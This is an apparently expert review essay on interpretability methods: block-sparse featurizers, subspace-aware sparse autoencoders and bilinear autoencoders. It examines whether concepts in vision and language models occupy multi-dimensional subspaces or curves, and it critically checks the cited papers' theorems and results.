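Grouping directions into blocks shortens the list of active ones. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller error, but they require more coordinates.

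The activations came from the last layer of DINOv3, an image model with 768 dimensions per image patch. To choose the accuracy, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Classification and segmentation barely got worse as long as at least 80 per cent of the variance remained, while depth estimation needed about 90 per cent.

At the 80 per cent level, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as larger blocks. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues consider the general advantage of blocks reliable, but not the exact best size.

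The main comparison increases the block size while keeping the total number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. Identifying the active blocks therefore takes the same number of bits at every size, so the advantage of larger blocks must come from a smaller remaining error. The comparison does not show how blocks would perform against an SAE with the same total number of directions.

They also gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. The average was about three by the *stable rank*, which discounts directions much weaker than the strongest one. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions, though they do not call this a final answer. The *effective rank*, which gives weak directions more weight, was about ten for the vanilla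 and Grassmannian versions.

### One block for the orientation of a curve

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curved lines of particular orientations. SAEs had found more directions for the orientations in between, but each neuron or direction covers only a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active at every orientation.

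They rotated a synthetic curve through 360° and split the block's output into harmonics of the angle. As a control, they replaced everything above the first harmonic in the input with noise of equal power. The table gives each harmonic's percentage of the variance.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 44 | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Output of the block | 59 | 18 | 12 | 7 |
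| Output of the block in the control | 66 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

So the higher harmonics come from the network, and the block weakens the second and third. The second harmonic repeats every 180°, which would explain why some neurons in this network respond the same way to a curve and its reverse.

The harmonics don't have to encode anything beyond the orientation, because a ring of neurons that each respond to a limited range of angles also produces higher harmonics. Narrower ranges make them stronger. The neurons that tile the orientations and the block with several harmonics may be two descriptions of the same arrangement.

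One activation could carry several values on a curve like this. If each of the first three harmonics traces a circle with the measured power, the best single-point approximation to an equally weighted sum of two points 45° apart leaves an error 23 per cent as long as the sum. For points 20° apart, the error is 4 per cent. Both errors are well above those for the earlier curve with two equally strong harmonics.

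### Why ordinary SAEs split features

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the block approach to language models. Its autoencoder, SASA, selects the blocks whose codes have the largest norms, much as the vanilla version does. It adds a nuclear norm penalty on the product of each block's encoder and decoder matrices, which pushes unneeded dimensions towards zero, so blocks can differ in effective size.

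They also give two reasons why an ordinary SAE splits a feature among many atoms. One is geometric. Suppose a feature fills a patch of the sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, and each activation may use only k atoms, with k < d. Reconstructing every point with an error of at most ε then takes at least

C (t/ε)^{(d−k)/k}

atoms, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. For k = 1 and an error of a tenth of the length, the bound is 100 C for d = 3 and 100,000 C for d = 6. If each activation may use d atoms, d atoms in total are enough.

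A curve does not fill such a patch if d is three or more. If the allowed error is 0.1, one atom covers an arc of length 0.2 on a curve whose points have length one, so a curve of length 10 needs at most about 50 atoms, however many dimensions it bends through. The exponential growth applies only to features that vary in many ways at once.

The other reason is the ℓ1 penalty. Suppose an SAE already has d perpendicular atoms that span the feature's subspace. With penalty λ, the best code for an activation with a large component along every atom leaves an error of size λ along each one. Adding a new atom lowers the loss if its correlation with this error exceeds λ, which a dual certificate would rule out. The diagonal between the existing atoms has correlation λ√d, so adding it lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a continuous path leads from the perpendicular atoms to a lower loss.

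They also argue that the splitting continues until the number of atoms is of order (t/λ)^{d−1}. The theorem does not prove this, and the incentive to split may become negligible much earlier. On a circle, 16 directions bring the average ℓ1 norm within 1.3 per cent of its limit. The argument does not apply to SAEs that keep a fixed number of atoms, because they have no ℓ1 penalty.

For SASA, they prove the reverse. If the data contain one feature that fills a sphere, only one block may be active at a time, and the penalty is not too large, then every global minimum stores the whole feature in a single block. A second block would need the same directions, so the objective would include the penalty for them twice.

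The inequality behind this proof also implies that a block can merge features that should stay separate. If two features never occur together and one block is large enough for both, merging them does not raise the objective, and it lowers the objective if their subspaces overlap. This may have happened in one SASA block in GPT-2, whose six directions respond to days, months, years and seasons. An earlier SAE had used 35 atoms for days, months and years alone. Dalili and Mahdavi present the block as a success, but days and months form separate circles in GPT-2. Six directions also cannot capture 90 per cent of the variance in these activations, which takes 14 dimensions.

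SASA's clearest experimental gain is a reduction in *absorption*, in which a general feature stops responding to some inputs because a more specific feature responds to them instead. With the same training data and budget on GPT-2, absorption was 0.046 for SASA and 0.114 for the best of five ordinary SAEs. An automated interpretability score was nearly the same for both (0.833 and 0.831), and SASA explained slightly less variance (98.9 against 99.3 per cent). On Mistral-7B, absorption was 18.3 per cent for SASA and 24.0 per cent for an SAE from earlier work trained on twice as much data.

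Dalili and Mahdavi attribute the saving in data to a theorem, but their bounds do not show a saving for features with few dimensions. For a three-dimensional feature in a 768-dimensional layer and an error of 0.1, about 1.2 million activations are enough to find the subspace with 95 per cent probability. The corresponding lower bound for an ordinary SAE is only a few hundred activations if C = 1. Under the same assumptions, the bounds favour blocks of about seven dimensions or more.

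### Describing a manifold by an equation

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use neither directions nor blocks of coordinates. Each variable in their autoencoder is a product of two linear readouts,

f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x),

and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries of x instead of x itself. Weighted sums of these variables are quadratic functions, which can describe ellipses, cones and similar shapes. For perpendicular directions u and v of length one, the equation (u · x)² + (v · x)² = 1 means that the component of x in their plane lies on the unit circle. It describes the circle without assigning a θ to any point.

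Dooms and Gauderis looked for such shapes by adding a bottleneck that mixes the variables and searching for groups that interact strongly. They combined ten variables into one quadratic function and used its three most important directions as the axes of a plot. The axes depend only on the autoencoder's weights, so researchers don't have to name a concept or choose example sentences beforehand. They inspected about 50 candidates from one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Dooms and Gauderis chose the published examples by eye and left causal tests for future work.

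Quadratic functions are less suited to sums of features. If x = m_1 + m_2, the products of x's entries include cross terms between m_1 and m_2, so they are not the sum of the products for each feature. A linear decomposition of these products therefore does not directly separate m_1 from m_2.

### One point or several

If each manifold contributes one point, θ adds little to the decomposition. The block provides the vector x_g, and θ is the parameter of the point on the curve that lies in the same direction. Finding θ is a search over one number that can be done after training.

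To steer SDXL, a model that generates images, Fel and colleagues first trained the blocks and then fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid of points to the activations inside one of them. Setting a block for hats to one grid point after another gradually changed the brim and crown of the generated hat. They show the images but do not measure whether following the grid works better than moving in a straight line.

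An explicit θ is needed when one activation contains several points of the same curve. The closest single point is then wrong, and separating the values of θ is a super-resolution problem. For a known curve with three harmonics, the semidefinite program would need a matrix with only eight rows for each activation.

These experiments do not test whether networks produce such mixtures. The synthetic data contain at most one point from each manifold, and the InceptionV1 test showed the network one curve at a time. Showing the network two crossing curves in the same image patch would be a natural test. The test requires the network's responses to the two curves to add up at least roughly, which the nonlinear layers may prevent.

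For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters in ordinary text with little between them. This is evidence against mixtures, because a mixture of two days would usually fall between the clusters.

None of the methods above learns an explicit curve a(θ) during training. A preliminary literature search found no paper that applies atomic norm minimization to network activations, though it could easily have missed one.

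### The case for a finite list

The simplest alternative is that networks mostly use a finite set of features and that SAEs can find them. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a 2026 ICML paper, predicts from this hypothesis that larger SAEs should keep the stable features of smaller ones and add new ones. SAEs for two large embedding models behaved this way. Features also recurred across different training data and between the two models.

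Atoms that tile a curve, however, should move as the dictionary grows. For example, eight evenly spaced directions on a circle share at most four with a set of twelve. A growing set of stable features is therefore evidence that many features are not tiled curves. A minority still could be, and Bhalla and colleagues did find that atoms from different SAEs matched poorly. Measuring stability separately for atoms on known manifolds would test between the two accounts.

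*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic units of a network, or atoms, as a finite set of directions that reconstruct its activations sparsely and remain distinguishable. If at most K atoms are active, the definition requires a coherence below 1/(2K − 1), which is Tropp's condition in another form. The paper's "stability" score measures how nearly a dictionary meets this condition. It does not compare SAEs of different sizes. The recommended SAEs, which have separate thresholds for positive and negative coefficients, scored above 98 per cent in all eight combinations of model and dataset and explained 86 to 97 per cent of the variance.

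Such scores make dense tiling unlikely. Neighbours among eight evenly spaced directions on a circle have a correlation of 0.71, while even two active atoms require a coherence below one third. The score is a quantile, so it could still miss a small number of crowded atoms. Hu and colleagues also weight the inner product by the activations, so their measure differs from ordinary coherence.

However, low coherence does not rule out curves, because two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of either sign can produce every point on a circle. The pair works as a block, but the dictionary does not record that the two atoms belong together. Hu and colleagues found that a basic unit of word meaning usually corresponds to several atoms from different layers. A finite list of atoms may therefore be a good dictionary and still need grouping.

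Before fitting a(θ), the user has to choose between a loop, an open curve, a surface, a branching shape and a set of separate points (which the weekdays appear to be). Using a list or a block also avoids this choice.

Matching activations to points on curves need not add much computing time. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, projecting an activation onto 4,096 blocks of six dimensions takes about 100 million multiplications. Comparing the result with 50 points on a curve in each block adds about one per cent to that, and using surfaces with 50 points in each direction adds about 60 per cent. Training is likely to be harder, because it would have to fit thousands of curves at the same time from activations that mix them.

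Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit poorly if applied directly to language or video, because features there may form hierarchies, overlap or change over time. But the lower absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B suggests that blocks can be useful for language, even if they do not describe its features exactly.
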